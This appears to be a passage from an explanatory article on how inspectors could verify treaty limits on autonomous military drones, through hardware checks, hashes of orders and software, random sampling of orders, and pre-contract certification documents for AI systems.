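Inspectors can check some limits by examining the hardware. They can weigh a warhead and estimate from a drone's battery how long it can stay in the air. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned from the missing antennas that operators probably couldn't call the drones off. A treaty could therefore set some of its limits on hardware, such as battery capacity, since a drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes can't search for six hours, whatever its software permits.

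A military could use hashes to show that nobody has rewritten its orders or software since an attack. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Before an attack, staff would send an outside body the hashes of the signed order and the software version, which reveal nothing useful about the contents. If the attack later looked unlawful, an inspector with security clearance could examine the original files and recalculate the hashes to confirm that the files hadn't changed. This wouldn't prove that the drone had loaded those files, and it wouldn't help if the military refused to produce them, although a refusal would raise suspicion.

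Inspectors could check a random sample of orders instead of reading every one. If 5 percent of a force's orders exceeded the agreed limits, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that did. The inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves from a complete list, because a force that chose it could leave out the orders that exceeded the limits.

Governments are more likely to accept such checks at home than from a rival. ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a document for each AI system that lists its training data, known failures and appropriate uses. Inspectors could compare that document with the orders to see whether commanders were ignoring a known failure, without examining the code.
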